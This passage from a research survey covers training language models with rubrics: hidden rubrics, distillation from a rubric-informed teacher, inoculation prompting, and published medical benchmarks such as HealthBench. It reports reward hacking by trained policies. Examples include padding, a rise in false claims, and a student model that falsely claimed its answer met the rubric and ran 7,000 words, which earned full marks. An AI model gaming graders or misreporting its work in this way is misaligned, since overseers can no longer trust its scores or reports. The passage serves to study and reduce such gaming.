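Hiding the rubric does little to correct a grader's errors or to discourage faults that few rubrics penalize, such as false claims and padding. Self-praise and vague text on the right topic can earn reward whatever the criteria are. Changing the grader helps more with these errors. Mahmoud and colleagues hid the rubric in all their runs. Judges without a rubric rated the trained medical policy 2.26 points below the untrained model when the training grader was weak, and 0.95 points below when it was strong.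 In science, the gap shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. The science policy trained with the strong grader still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained model, so better grading did not make up for what the rubrics left out.

Hiding the rubric also has a drawback when a rare criterion matters. A policy has as little opportunity to learn a criterion that appears in 1 percent of rubrics as it has to game it, even if the criterion concerns an emergency.

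## Training with the rubric and then taking it away

A model can learn from a rubric during training and still have to answer without one afterward. RuscaRL gradually removes criteria from the model's prompt during training. Other methods give the rubric to a second model, the teacher, instead of putting it in the first model's prompt, and train the first model to imitate the teacher. The idea is older than language models, and there is a mathematical limit to how much of the teacher's advantage the first model can gain.

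### Learning from a better-informed teacher

In 2009, Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced learning using privileged information, in which training examples come with extra information that the model won't have when it is used. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program that classifies biopsy images as cancerous or healthy. During training, each image comes with an oncologist's report, which the program won't have when it classifies new images.

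Lopez-Paz and colleagues connected this idea with distillation, in which a simple model (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of a more complex one (the teacher). The teacher's predictions are probabilities, so they contain more information than a plain label. For instance, a 60 percent chance of cancer indicates a close case. In the combined method, the teacher learns from the privileged information, and the student learns from the ordinary input, using a mix of true labels and the teacher's probabilities.

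One test of the method used artificial data with 200 training examples and 50 features each. Only three features determined the right label, and the teacher received only those three. When the same three features mattered in every example, learning from the teacher raised the student's accuracy from 89 to 97 percent, close to the teacher's 98. When a different random three mattered in each example, the teacher still reached 96 percent, but the student scored only 56 percent, compared with 55 without a teacher, because it could not determine which features mattered in a new example.

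A rubric can contain both general criteria and criteria written for one question. A general criterion, such as putting urgent advice first, applies to many questions, so a student can learn it and follow it without seeing the rubric. A criterion written for one question helps after the rubric is removed only if the student could have inferred it from the question.

### How a teacher with the rubric trains a student

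In 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, an early use of this approach with language models. The researchers put safety rules in a model's prompt and had it write reasoning and answers. They then removed the rules from the prompt and trained the model on this output, so that it would learn to apply the rules from memory.

A student that copies complete answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer. At each token, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. When the teacher is the same model with extra text in its prompt, researchers call the method on-policy self-distillation. Several papers from 2026 use a rubric as the extra text.

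For a question x with rubric R, the student S writes an answer y, and training tries to minimize:

loss = average over x, R and y of Σₜ D( T(· | x, R, y<t) ‖ S(· | x, y<t) )

Here y<t is the answer before position t. T gives the next-token probabilities of the teacher, which has the rubric in its prompt, and S gives those of the student, which does not. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

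Suppose the student has begun its answer about the feverish infant with "This is probably a mild virus, so you can". A teacher with the rubric gives "wait" a low probability as the next word, and the loss lowers the student's probability toward the teacher's. This method gets a training signal from every token and needs no grader, whereas GRPO would give the whole answer a single reward.

### The best a student can do

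The student doesn't see R, so it has to give the same probabilities whichever rubric the teacher has. Let T_R be the teacher's probabilities with rubric R. Let T̄ be their average over all the rubrics the question might have, with likelier rubrics counting for more. With the KL divergence, the average loss at one position splits into two parts:

average of D(T_R ‖ S) = D(T̄ ‖ S) + average of D(T_R ‖ T̄)

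Training can bring the first part to zero by making S equal to T̄. The second part doesn't contain S, so training can't reduce it. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) both prove this for privileged information in general. The second part equals the mutual information between the hidden text and the teacher's next token, which measures how much the hidden text helps to predict that token.

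Matching the average can produce poor answers. Suppose half of the rubrics for the infant question come from Britain and require the emergency number 999, and half come from the United States and require 911. The parent's message doesn't mention a country. With a rubric, the teacher writes the listed number 90 percent of the time, "your local emergency number" 9.9 percent of the time, and the other country's number 0.1 percent of the time. The best student writes 999 in 45 percent of its answers and 911 in another 45 percent, so it gives the wrong number almost half the time. It seldom writes "your local emergency number", which suits a writer who doesn't know the country, because the teacher seldom uses that phrase when its rubric lists a number.

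Some methods swap the two models in D, which penalizes the student more for text to which the teacher assigns low probability. The best student's probabilities are then a geometric average of the teacher's, which favors wording that is plausible under every rubric. In this example, the student would write "your local emergency number" 62 percent of the time.

In some cases, the student learns nothing from the teacher. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a student that writes random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's answer in advance and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. The student can't predict that bit from what it has written so far, so averaging the teacher over both possible values gives a coin toss, which is what the student was doing already. With ten bits, the student still succeeds 0.2 percent of the time.

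### Details the student had no basis for

A student can get below this limit on its training questions by memorizing which hidden text goes with which question. *Self-Distilled RLVR* explains how this can happen. Each update compares the student with a teacher that has one particular solution, and the pull toward that solution's details cancels out only on average. General lessons dominate the updates early in training, but the details have more influence once the student has learned most of those lessons.

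Yang and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on visual reasoning problems with a teacher that had a worked solution. The model's accuracy on held-out problems peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The model never saw the solution, but it mentioned one increasingly often throughout the 100 steps. In one answer, it wrote that "the reference solution says" something that contradicted its calculation, and then rechecked its work.

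In their remedy, the final answer's correctness determines whether the tokens in a response become more or less likely. The teacher only adjusts how much credit or blame each token gets, by at most 20 percent. The resulting model averaged 56.2 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 53.9 for GRPO, 52.5 for self-distillation and 51.5 for the untrained model.

Teachers that have the solution also express less uncertainty, which can make the student worse at reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) asked the teacher to include more of its doubts. This restored some of the uncertainty, but the student's performance still dropped substantially. The emergency number example has the same problem, since a teacher that has the answer can't demonstrate what to do without it.

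Hossain and colleagues found that the teacher's advantage is largest on problems the student is failing. They cut off a small model's math solutions partway and had the model continue them with or without a reference solution. The model reached the right answer in 77 percent of continuations with the reference and 37 percent without it when the original attempt had failed, compared with 99 and 95 percent when the original attempt had succeeded. About 70 percent of the training updates came from attempts that never reached a correct answer, so most of the teaching relied on information the student would not have later. Training only on successful attempts gave gains of 3.2 to 3.8 points at three model sizes, while the gain from ordinary self-distillation shrank from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest.

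Explicit leaks do not always occur. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found no increase in leaked information as training progressed on TauBench, a test of agents that use tools. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) searched a model's outputs for phrases such as "the rubric says" and found none in 50 samples produced with one prompting method. But a search like this would miss a student that writes "call 911" with no reason to think the parent is in the United States.

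*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, proposes that privileged information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. By that standard, general criteria should be safer than a worked solution, but a rubric that specifies a dose of sodium bicarbonate may not be.

### How much carries over from a rubric

In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was a frozen copy of the untrained student with the rubric in its prompt. The rubric raised the teacher's scores by 43 to 46 points on medical questions and 31 to 35 points on science questions. After training, students answering without the rubric had improved by an average of 8.8 points in medicine and 3.5 in science, or roughly 20 and 11 percent of the teacher's gain. These shares are approximate because the untrained models' scores differed between the two comparisons.

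Some of the missing advantage must come from details that nobody could infer from the question, but a student can still learn more than it does from distillation. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the rubric to a 32-billion-parameter teacher and distilled it into smaller students, which leveled off well below the teacher. They then trained the students further with GRPO and a hidden rubric. On HealthBench, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 0.582 after distillation and 0.673 after GRPO. The grader for this test had instructions to quote supporting text and to give no credit for merely claiming to meet a criterion.

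Distillation also seems to cause less padding than GRPO training on rubric rewards. Rezaei and colleagues compared the two methods across four models and found similar average gains. In medicine, scores rose by 6.1 points with distillation and 5.9 with GRPO, and in science by 4.9 and 4.5. On the two older models, GRPO's answers were 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as distillation's at their best checkpoints. In a separate check of one model's medical answers, a language model extracted the factual claims and judged whether each was true. The untrained model made 15.8 claims per answer, of which 30.5 percent were judged false. By the end of training, GRPO had raised this to 38.4 claims, with 45.1 percent judged false, and distillation to 25.8 claims, with 35.1 percent judged false.

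One likely reason is that a distilled student isn't trained to raise a score. It can learn gaming from the teacher, but a frozen teacher doesn't get better at gaming as training continues. The teacher doesn't get better at answering either, so GRPO can outperform distillation when it has a good grader. With a stronger training grader, GRPO peaked at 39.2 on science questions, compared with 35.9 for distillation.

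*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) compared several ways of using the same physician-written rubrics. The table gives the best HealthBench score for each method. None of the trained models had the rubric in its prompt during the test.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO with a hidden rubric | Distillation, teacher has a model answer | Distillation, teacher has the rubric | Fine-tuning on answers written with the rubric |
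|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.215 | 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.347 | 0.226 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.213 | 0.176 |

GRPO did much worse here than in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, so its disadvantage may depend on the training setup. The rubric's advantage over a model answer is more consistent, and Bablani and colleagues found it again on science questions. A model answer is only one of many good answers and may look nothing like a student's attempt, while a rubric applies to any attempt. On the students' own answers, the rubric changed the teacher's predictions 1.7 times as much as a model answer did.

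The last column shows that access to the rubric's information was not enough to improve either model. Each model wrote answers with the rubric in its prompt and then trained on them with the rubric removed, much as in deliberative alignment. The 7B model did not improve, and the 14B model got worse. Distillation also failed when the teacher wrote the answers instead of the student, leaving the 7B model at 0.154, below its score before training.

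Almost all of these results are rubric scores, so a student that had learned to tailor its answers to the usual criteria would score well. The count of false claims is the main independent evidence. Bablani and colleagues also warn that an inaccurate or incomplete rubric could pass harmful advice or omissions on to the student.

One safeguard is to use the rubric for teaching but not for the reward. In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to shop online, query databases and handle household objects in a simulation, and rewarded them for completing the tasks. In 62.9 percent of groups, every attempt earned the same reward, so GRPO produced no training signal. A teacher with descriptions of good behavior still provided one for those groups. The agent gains no reward by appearing to satisfy the descriptions, although it could still copy a teacher that does so. Open-ended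 writing usually lacks a reward that is independent of the rubric.

Another approach is to train the student to write its own rubric. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) trains a student to produce criteria from the question alone, with guidance from a teacher that also has a reference answer. The limit on distillation still applies, because the student can't infer criteria that depend on information missing from the question.

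### Giving the rubric only to the grader

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) also describes its rubrics as privileged information, but only the grader receives them. A language model extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan to reach each goal. A 30-billion-parameter policy wrote plans from the goals alone, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them against the criteria. The copy could grade usefully because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing the plan.

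The policy learned only from scores, so it had no text to imitate that was written with the rubric. The reward was the share of criteria a plan met, minus one point if the plan exceeded 750 words. The policy also improved in fields it had not trained on. After training on medical goals, its score on machine learning goals rose by 15 percent in relative terms, which suggests that it had learned general features of good plans.

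As a check that didn't depend on the rubric, 25 human experts compared plans for 100 machine learning goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the other plan twice. But the experts found the trained model's plans somewhat less clear to carry out and less feasible, preferring them on feasibility only 36 percent of the time.

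Training for longer led to gaming. Scores from the policy's own grader kept rising, but after about step 120 a stronger grader's scores stopped keeping pace, and the plans began to include unnecessary details. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. They didn't do a run in which the policy could see the rubric, so the experts' approval doesn't show that hiding it helped.

Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on reference plans that another model had written with access to the paper and the rubric. The reference plans met 24.1 percent of the criteria. The smaller model's plans met 12.0 percent before fine-tuning and only 3.4 percent after. The model had picked up the style of the reference plans, down to the same first word, but no longer followed requirements stated in the goal.

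### Whether gaming persists without the rubric

*OPD Before RL* comes closest to testing whether gaming persists after the rubric is removed. In the comparison condition, the teacher had the rubric in its prompt and was told to write complete answers that maximized the score without mentioning the rubric. A student learned to reproduce these answers from the question alone, then trained with GRPO on a hidden rubric. On science questions, its answers increasingly included false claims that they met the requirements. By step 600, a search for phrases used to make such claims flagged 75.2 percent of its answers, compared with 1.7 percent for the student that had started with on-policy distillation.

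One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The first student described a derivation without giving it, claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and received full marks. The distilled student wrote out formulas and received 0.648. Wang and colleagues then told the same grader to ignore such claims and rescore the flagged answers. The first student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled student's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

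Neither student had a rubric in its prompt. The first student probably learned a few such claims from its teacher's answers, and GRPO then made them more common because the grader rewarded them. Both teachers had the rubric, so how each student learned from its teacher seems to have mattered a great deal. A student that copies whole answers also copies any claims in them, while a distilled student gets the teacher's feedback on text it wrote itself.

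The main comparison covers only these two students, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the rubric and how much from fine-tuning on complete answers. In a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score, the student still learned to write outlines that earned credit but lacked the required content, so that instruction was not the only cause.

RuscaRL tests disclosure more directly, because it puts criteria in the policy's own prompt. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, RuscaRL did no more lasting damage than training with a hidden rubric. But the policy saw the criteria only early in training, and hidden-rubric training also causes gaming, which could have masked any lasting difference from those early steps. For scoring methods other than rubrics, *School of Reward Hacks* showed that habits learned when the method is disclosed can spread to new tasks.

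### Inoculation prompting and recontextualization

Inoculation prompting is one way to keep an unwanted behavior from persisting when the training prompt is no longer used. Developers explicitly ask for the behavior in the training prompts, then leave that request out of later prompts. For example, to keep a coding model from learning to cheat on tests, they could ask during training for code that passes only the given tests. Because the prompt already asks for cheating, the model is less likely to learn to cheat by default.

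*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) applied this to training on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant", the trained model showed no such malice under ordinary prompts. Telling the model that it was evil still brought the malice back, and prompts about writing code did so to some degree, including one that said the model wrote secure code.

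Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the method can remove one trait and keep another. They trained a model on half of a set of 3,372 instructions, using a signal that favored playful, brief answers, and tested it on the other half. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became hardly any briefer but almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts. If a prompt brings out a trait too strongly, the model can end up with less of that trait than it had before training.

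An inoculation prompt works well only if it brings out the unwanted behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to do this, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) proposed a related method called recontextualization. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages the unwanted behavior, and is then trained on them as if the prompt had permitted it. This teaches the model to avoid the behavior even when the prompt allows it. In several settings, they reported less gaming of flawed training signals, such as writing code to pass incorrect tests.

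RuscaRL does roughly the opposite when it generates answers with criteria in the prompt, then treats them as answers to the question alone. Any gaming the criteria encouraged can therefore become part of the model's default behavior, along with any improvement.

Keeping the rubric in the prompt during the update might confine the gaming to prompts that include a rubric, but it would confine the benefit too. When Zhou and colleagues tried this, the model did worse without the rubric than one trained with a hidden rubric. A rubric brings out useful content as well as gaming, so it makes a poor inoculation prompt. A better one would ask only for the gaming, perhaps by telling the policy to satisfy the checklist even where this doesn't help the reader. The side effects that Tan and colleagues found suggest that a model trained this way might write hollow answers whenever a user supplies a checklist.

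Nobody seems to have tested inoculation prompting or recontextualization with a written rubric in the policy's prompt. It also seems that no one has shown a policy its rubric for most of training, removed it, and then measured gaming with criteria from outside the rubric. Such an experiment would need versions with and without an inoculation prompt, and test questions with and without a checklist.

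## Published medical rubrics

The best-known public medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in May 2025. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested RuscaRL on it, and Yang and colleagues distilled their 29 reusable criteria from it.

### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging replies to them, or about ten per conversation. The conversations came partly from language models and partly from people trying to expose models' weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

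Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the test, describes the same scoring as the feverish infant example, except that a single reply can score below zero. About 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness, 33 percent accuracy, and only 8 percent the quality of communication. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13 percent, those who had help from the models of April 2025 scored 48 percent, and the models alone scored 49 percent. Perhaps the unaided physicians lost points for completeness because they wrote briefly.

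The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with one another. But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments on 34 criteria and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases, and in 25.8 percent of those about emergency referrals.

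*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench reviewed by clinicians, found similar problems. Two physicians' scores for the same 78 cases differed by an average of 23.5 points out of 100. On 52 English cases, model graders agreed with HealthBench's physicians slightly less than the physicians agreed with each other (0.67 compared with 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). A single reply's score is therefore unreliable, although averages over thousands of replies are steadier.

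Scores also depend on the grader. Inspect Evals measured o3 at 50.5 percent using GPT-4o-mini as the grader and a sample of 250 conversations, while OpenAI had reported 60 percent. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, Inspect Evals measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 20.5 percent, compared with a reported 2 percent.

OpenAI put the full HealthBench evaluation and its data on GitHub and invited feedback, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). It has since added two more tests, HealthBench Professional (2026) and MentalHealthBench (2026). HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations with clinicians and 1,135 criteria. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes as an open benchmark. It has 1,215 conversations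 in eleven languages and 5,262 criteria, 39 percent of which are penalties.

### How published criteria reach a policy

If a policy's training text includes a conversation and its published rubric, the policy could memorize what the reply should contain. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria for medical questions in an untrained model's prompt, its average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.75, higher than hidden-rubric training achieved at any point. A policy that had memorized every criterion in a test could gain about as much on that test without being any better at answering new questions.

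In practice, models probably memorize published rubrics much less completely, because a few public files make up a tiny part of their training text. If a model has memorized a rubric, removing it from the prompt can't help, because the criteria are already in the model's weights. Developers can filter the files out of the training data, but copies and translations make this harder.

Developers can also deliberately train on the released rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 randomly chosen HealthBench conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. This split prevents the policy from learning the test questions' rubrics during that training, but the two sets still share criteria. HealthBench includes 3,671 conversations built around 34 criteria that physicians broadly agreed on. Each of these criteria applies to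 more than 100 conversations on average, so a random split puts most of the 34 in both the training and the test set.

A higher score on the 1,000 test conversations shows that the policy has learned what HealthBench's physicians tend to reward. Much of this may be good medical practice, but the split can't measure how much. Leaving the rubric out of the prompt would keep the policy from copying details during training, but the policy could still learn the recurring criteria.

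A third possibility is that developers write new rubrics in the style of the published ones. The policy would never train on a HealthBench question or criterion, but it may learn the same habits. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical rubrics from another collection, using a strong grader, and its HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 31.6 percent. However, judges without a rubric rated the same policy's medical answers below the untrained model's.

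The two sets of rubrics favor similar answers. Like the training rubrics, HealthBench gives most of its weight (76.1 percent) to criteria that reward an answer for including something. During training, the policy's replies to HealthBench questions grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Skalnes and colleagues found that satisfying the details of one rubric rarely improved an answer's score on another, so general habits seem more likely to explain the gain.

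Hiding the rubric in these runs did not prevent any of this. But the result doesn't show that publishing HealthBench was the cause, because developers might have written similar rubrics anyway.

### Baichuan-M2 and the judgment of clinicians

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter medical model that the Chinese company Baichuan trained partly with rubrics similar to HealthBench's. A language model proposed criteria, and clinicians chose the ones that suited each case and gave them weights from −10 to 10. The developers used these examples to train a rubric generator, which wrote criteria for new questions and for conversations with a simulated patient. A grader then scored the medical model's answers against these criteria.

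In a check on 100 cases, the generator's criteria were consistent with those experts chose 92.7 percent of the time. However, two criteria counted as consistent if they belonged to the same broad dimension, such as diagnostic accuracy, so the generated criteria could have covered the right topics and still specified the wrong details.

Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard. GPT-5, at 46.2, was the only other model above 32 at the time. To test the model outside HealthBench, the developers took 57 complex cases from leading Chinese hospitals and had medical experts compare its answers with those of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The experts preferred Baichuan-M2 on communication in 67 percent of evaluations, partly because it was more concise and easier to read. Its advantage was smaller on diagnosis (43 percent) and safety (34 percent). The experts still preferred it more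 often than gpt-oss-120B on both, so many of the other evaluations must have been ties.

These judgments are encouraging, because a model that had only learned to pad its answers would be unlikely to win on concision. But they don't show what the rubrics contributed, because the experts compared two companies' models rather than Baichuan-M2 before and after rubric training. Baichuan-M2 had also trained on medical textbooks, guidelines and two million example answers, and its developers attribute part of its advantage to following Chinese guidelines more closely.

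Results on other tests are similarly hard to interpret. The model improved notably on two sets of exam-style questions, SuperGPQA and MedXQA, but during an earlier stage of training that rewarded exact answers. The finished model matched or beat Qwen3-32B on seven general tests, including a writing test, so there is no sign that rubric training did broad damage.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that the successor model scored higher still, with 65.1 on HealthBench and 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 63.3 and 42.0 for GPT-5.2-High. It also reports the lowest hallucination rate of the models compared, at 3.5 percent. A high score alone isn't evidence of gaming, since a model that gives excellent medical advice should also do well on HealthBench.

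### Answer length and coverage

Longer replies have more chances to meet criteria. Baichuan-M2's developers noticed that training with rubrics made the model "cover everything", which added repetition and gave users more to read. They responded with a bonus for short answers:

bonus = 4 ÷ √(answer length)

If length is measured in tokens, a 400-token answer would earn a bonus of 0.2 and a 1,600-token answer would earn 0.1. To keep the policy from simply writing less, the bonus applied only to answers that scored well within their group, and only when the group's rubric scores were already high. On a sample of HealthBench conversations, the model's answers became shorter while its score continued to rise.

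Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. Yang and colleagues trained a policy with reusable criteria, and its answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model and 425 for a policy trained on physicians' own criteria. Yang and colleagues caution that a short answer can still exploit the rubric.

HealthBench Professional introduced a length correction that lowers the scores of long replies and raises those of short ones, in proportion to the number of characters. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies it to a medical model, KMed-31B, and to two general models. On HealthBench Professional, each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.94 points. On HealthBench Hard, the report uses a rate of 7.84 points. The table gives the adjusted scores and the average lengths they imply.

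| Model | Hard, adjusted score | Hard, characters | Professional, adjusted score | Professional, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 25.3 | 4,100 | 43.1 | 4,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.2 | 1,700 | 59.1 | 3,100 |

The third model, Claude Opus 5, had adjusted scores of 32.0 on HealthBench Hard and 57.8 on HealthBench Professional.

The length correction can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's replies are about 2,400 characters longer than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which lowers its corrected score by about 19 points relative to GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 16 points after the correction, so KMed-31B must have led by about 3 points before it. On HealthBench Professional, the difference in length accounts for only about 4 points of a 16-point gap, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads with or without the correction.

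This doesn't mean KMed-31B gamed the test. Its developers did not limit the length of its answers, and some of the extra text may have been useful. A length correction treats a helpful warning and a repeated sentence the same way, so it can also penalize replies that are long for good reason.

Scores from different years are hard to compare for the same reason. OpenAI reported an unadjusted HealthBench score of 67.2 for GPT-5 in 2025. LLMReference's *HealthBench* results page lists a preview of GPT-5.6 at 55.6 before adjustment and 57.0 after it, with replies averaging 1,764 characters. The drop from 67.2 to 55.6 could reflect shorter replies rather than worse advice.

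The correction also gives developers a new target. *MDIA* (2026) describes a multi-agent diagnostic system that its developers tuned on HealthBench Professional. They found that replies under 2,000 characters scored worst, while those over 5,000 lost more to the length penalty than they gained from the rubric. So they told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler, but never details such as drug doses, time limits and warning signs.

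The average reply shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score improved. At the rate the *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives for HealthBench Professional, the cut alone adds 4.7 points. Clinicians need doses and warning signs and may well prefer a shorter reply, so this isn't necessarily gaming. But the developers tuned the system on the same conversations they used to measure it, so its score is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new ones. The example also shows that developers can fit a system to a public rubric by changing its instructions, without any training.

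Better criteria could reduce the advantage of long replies more directly. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians weighted each criterion by clinical importance and potential harm, not by expected answer length. They also merged or split overlapping criteria so that no medical claim could earn points twice.

### Public and private rubrics

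A strong reason to publish a rubric is that other people can find its mistakes. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five language models look for flaws in HealthBench Professional. A majority of the five judged 55.9 percent of the criteria to be misaligned with the task or too rigid. They also judged that the rubrics for 89.1 percent of conversations left out something the prompt called for. The models often disagreed about which criteria were flawed, so these figures are rough, and clinicians would need to confirm them.

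Dixit and Hosseini then tested the effect of one kind of flaw. Some criteria give full points for "at least one of the following", so a reply that mentions one item earns as much as a reply that mentions them all. When the researchers split these criteria into separate items and graded the same replies again, scores fell by 8 to 16 points in the affected conversations. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores, because it allowed partial credit. The ranking of six models didn't change, but a policy trained on "at least one" criteria gets no extra reward for mentioning a second item.

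Publishing a rubric also lets other researchers reproduce results and adapt the criteria. Inspect Evals needed HealthBench's data to show how much the grader matters, and *JHealthBench-L* built on the same criteria. Developers can also ask for corrections before finalizing a rubric. In September 2026, Spring Health (2026), a mental health company, opened a safety rubric on harm from other people for public comment.

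The argument for keeping rubrics private is that scores mean less once developers can train on the criteria or tune their systems to them. Medscape, a medical information company, reports results on public benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional, and uses its own proprietary framework, ClinVal, to evaluate and refine its AI (Medscape, 2026). Clinicians developed ClinVal, but outsiders can't audit it as easily as Dixit and Hosseini audited a public framework. A company can also still tune its product to its own private test.

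Another option is to publish the method and keep changing the questions. Sword Health's *MindEval* argues that a fixed set of test questions is easier to overfit. In its test of mental health support, a language model plays the patient and produces new conversations for each model evaluated. This makes it harder to memorize a good reply, but a policy can still learn general criteria that apply to every conversation. The patient profiles are also fixed, so some details will recur.

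The organization behind a test could keep its rubric partly private by publishing the criteria for a random half of its conversations and letting a few outside clinicians inspect the rest in confidence. Other researchers could then check the style and quality of the published criteria, and the private half would still provide a test that developers hadn't seen.

This arrangement would also help measure the effect of publication, which no study seems to have isolated. HealthBench scores have risen since 2025, but models have improved in many other ways since then. If the same physicians wrote both halves, models released later should improve about equally on each unless publication affects their scores. A larger gain on the public half would suggest that the published criteria had influenced the models through their training data or their developers' choices.

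The comparison would miss part of the effect, though. A policy trained on the public half, or on imitations of it, would learn habits that the physicians reward in both halves, such as covering many points, so its scores would rise on the private half too.

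## What exams and incentive theory say about disclosure

Teachers and employers also have to decide how much to reveal in advance about how they will judge people's work. Schools have tried disclosure with students, and economists have worked out when it should lead to better work.

### Rubrics in the classroom

Many teachers give students the rubric with the assignment. Across 21 studies with control groups, students who had rubrics scored on average 0.57 standard deviations higher than students without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.83. Smaller studies tended to show larger effects, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Correcting for moderate bias of this kind lowers the average to 0.45, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 67th percentile. Correcting for severe bias lowers it to 0.33.

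The effect varies so much between studies that in a new one it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.56 to 1.70, which implies that rubrics would lower scores in roughly one new study in seven. The number of criteria and quality levels made no significant difference. Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, looked for what the successful cases had in common. In those cases, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students produced work, received feedback or assessed the work themselves, and then revised it.

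These averages don't isolate the effect of seeing the criteria, because the studies combined rubrics with self-assessment or peer assessment, and most added other help, such as model assignments. Graders may also use the same rubric to judge whether students have improved. A student could then score higher just by covering the listed criteria, so a higher score is weak evidence of better work. The same is true for a policy that sees its rubric. Rubrics had smaller effects on how well students planned and monitored their own learning (0.23, with a confidence interval that includes zero) and on their confidence in their abilities (0.18), although only a handful of studies measured either.

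Critics worry that students write to the criteria. *Assessment as learning?* (Torrance, 2007), a study of post-secondary education and training, argues that explicit objectives, criteria and feedback can come to dominate learning, a result critics call "criteria compliance". However, *Transparency in Assessment* (Jönsson and Prins) cites research suggesting that explicit criteria can improve performance, reduce anxiety and help students manage their own learning. Defenders of rubrics also reply that the critics rely mostly on anecdotes and personal experience. That complaint is fair, but a study that grades students with the rubric they were shown can't settle the question, because criteria compliance would also produce high scores.

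### Gains that a second test does not confirm

A second test of the same subject can help show whether higher scores reflect learning. Students who have learned more mathematics should score higher on any good mathematics test. If scores rise mainly on the test that has consequences, the extra gain on that test is called score inflation.

*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) cites several studies, including work by Daniel Koretz, suggesting that preparing for high-stakes tests produces gains that don't carry over to other exams. Koretz also found survey evidence that elementary teachers in Kentucky had shifted time for mathematics and science between grades to match the subjects tested in each grade.

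Jacob's own study concerns a policy that Chicago's public schools introduced in 1996–97. Students in third, sixth and eighth grade needed a minimum score in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. The district also put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their students met national norms in reading, and teachers at those schools risked reassignment or dismissal. In the first year, 71 elementary schools with more than 45,000 students were on probation. Nearly half of the third graders subject to the policy missed the minimum in 1997 and had to attend summer school. About a fifth of third graders eventually repeated the year.

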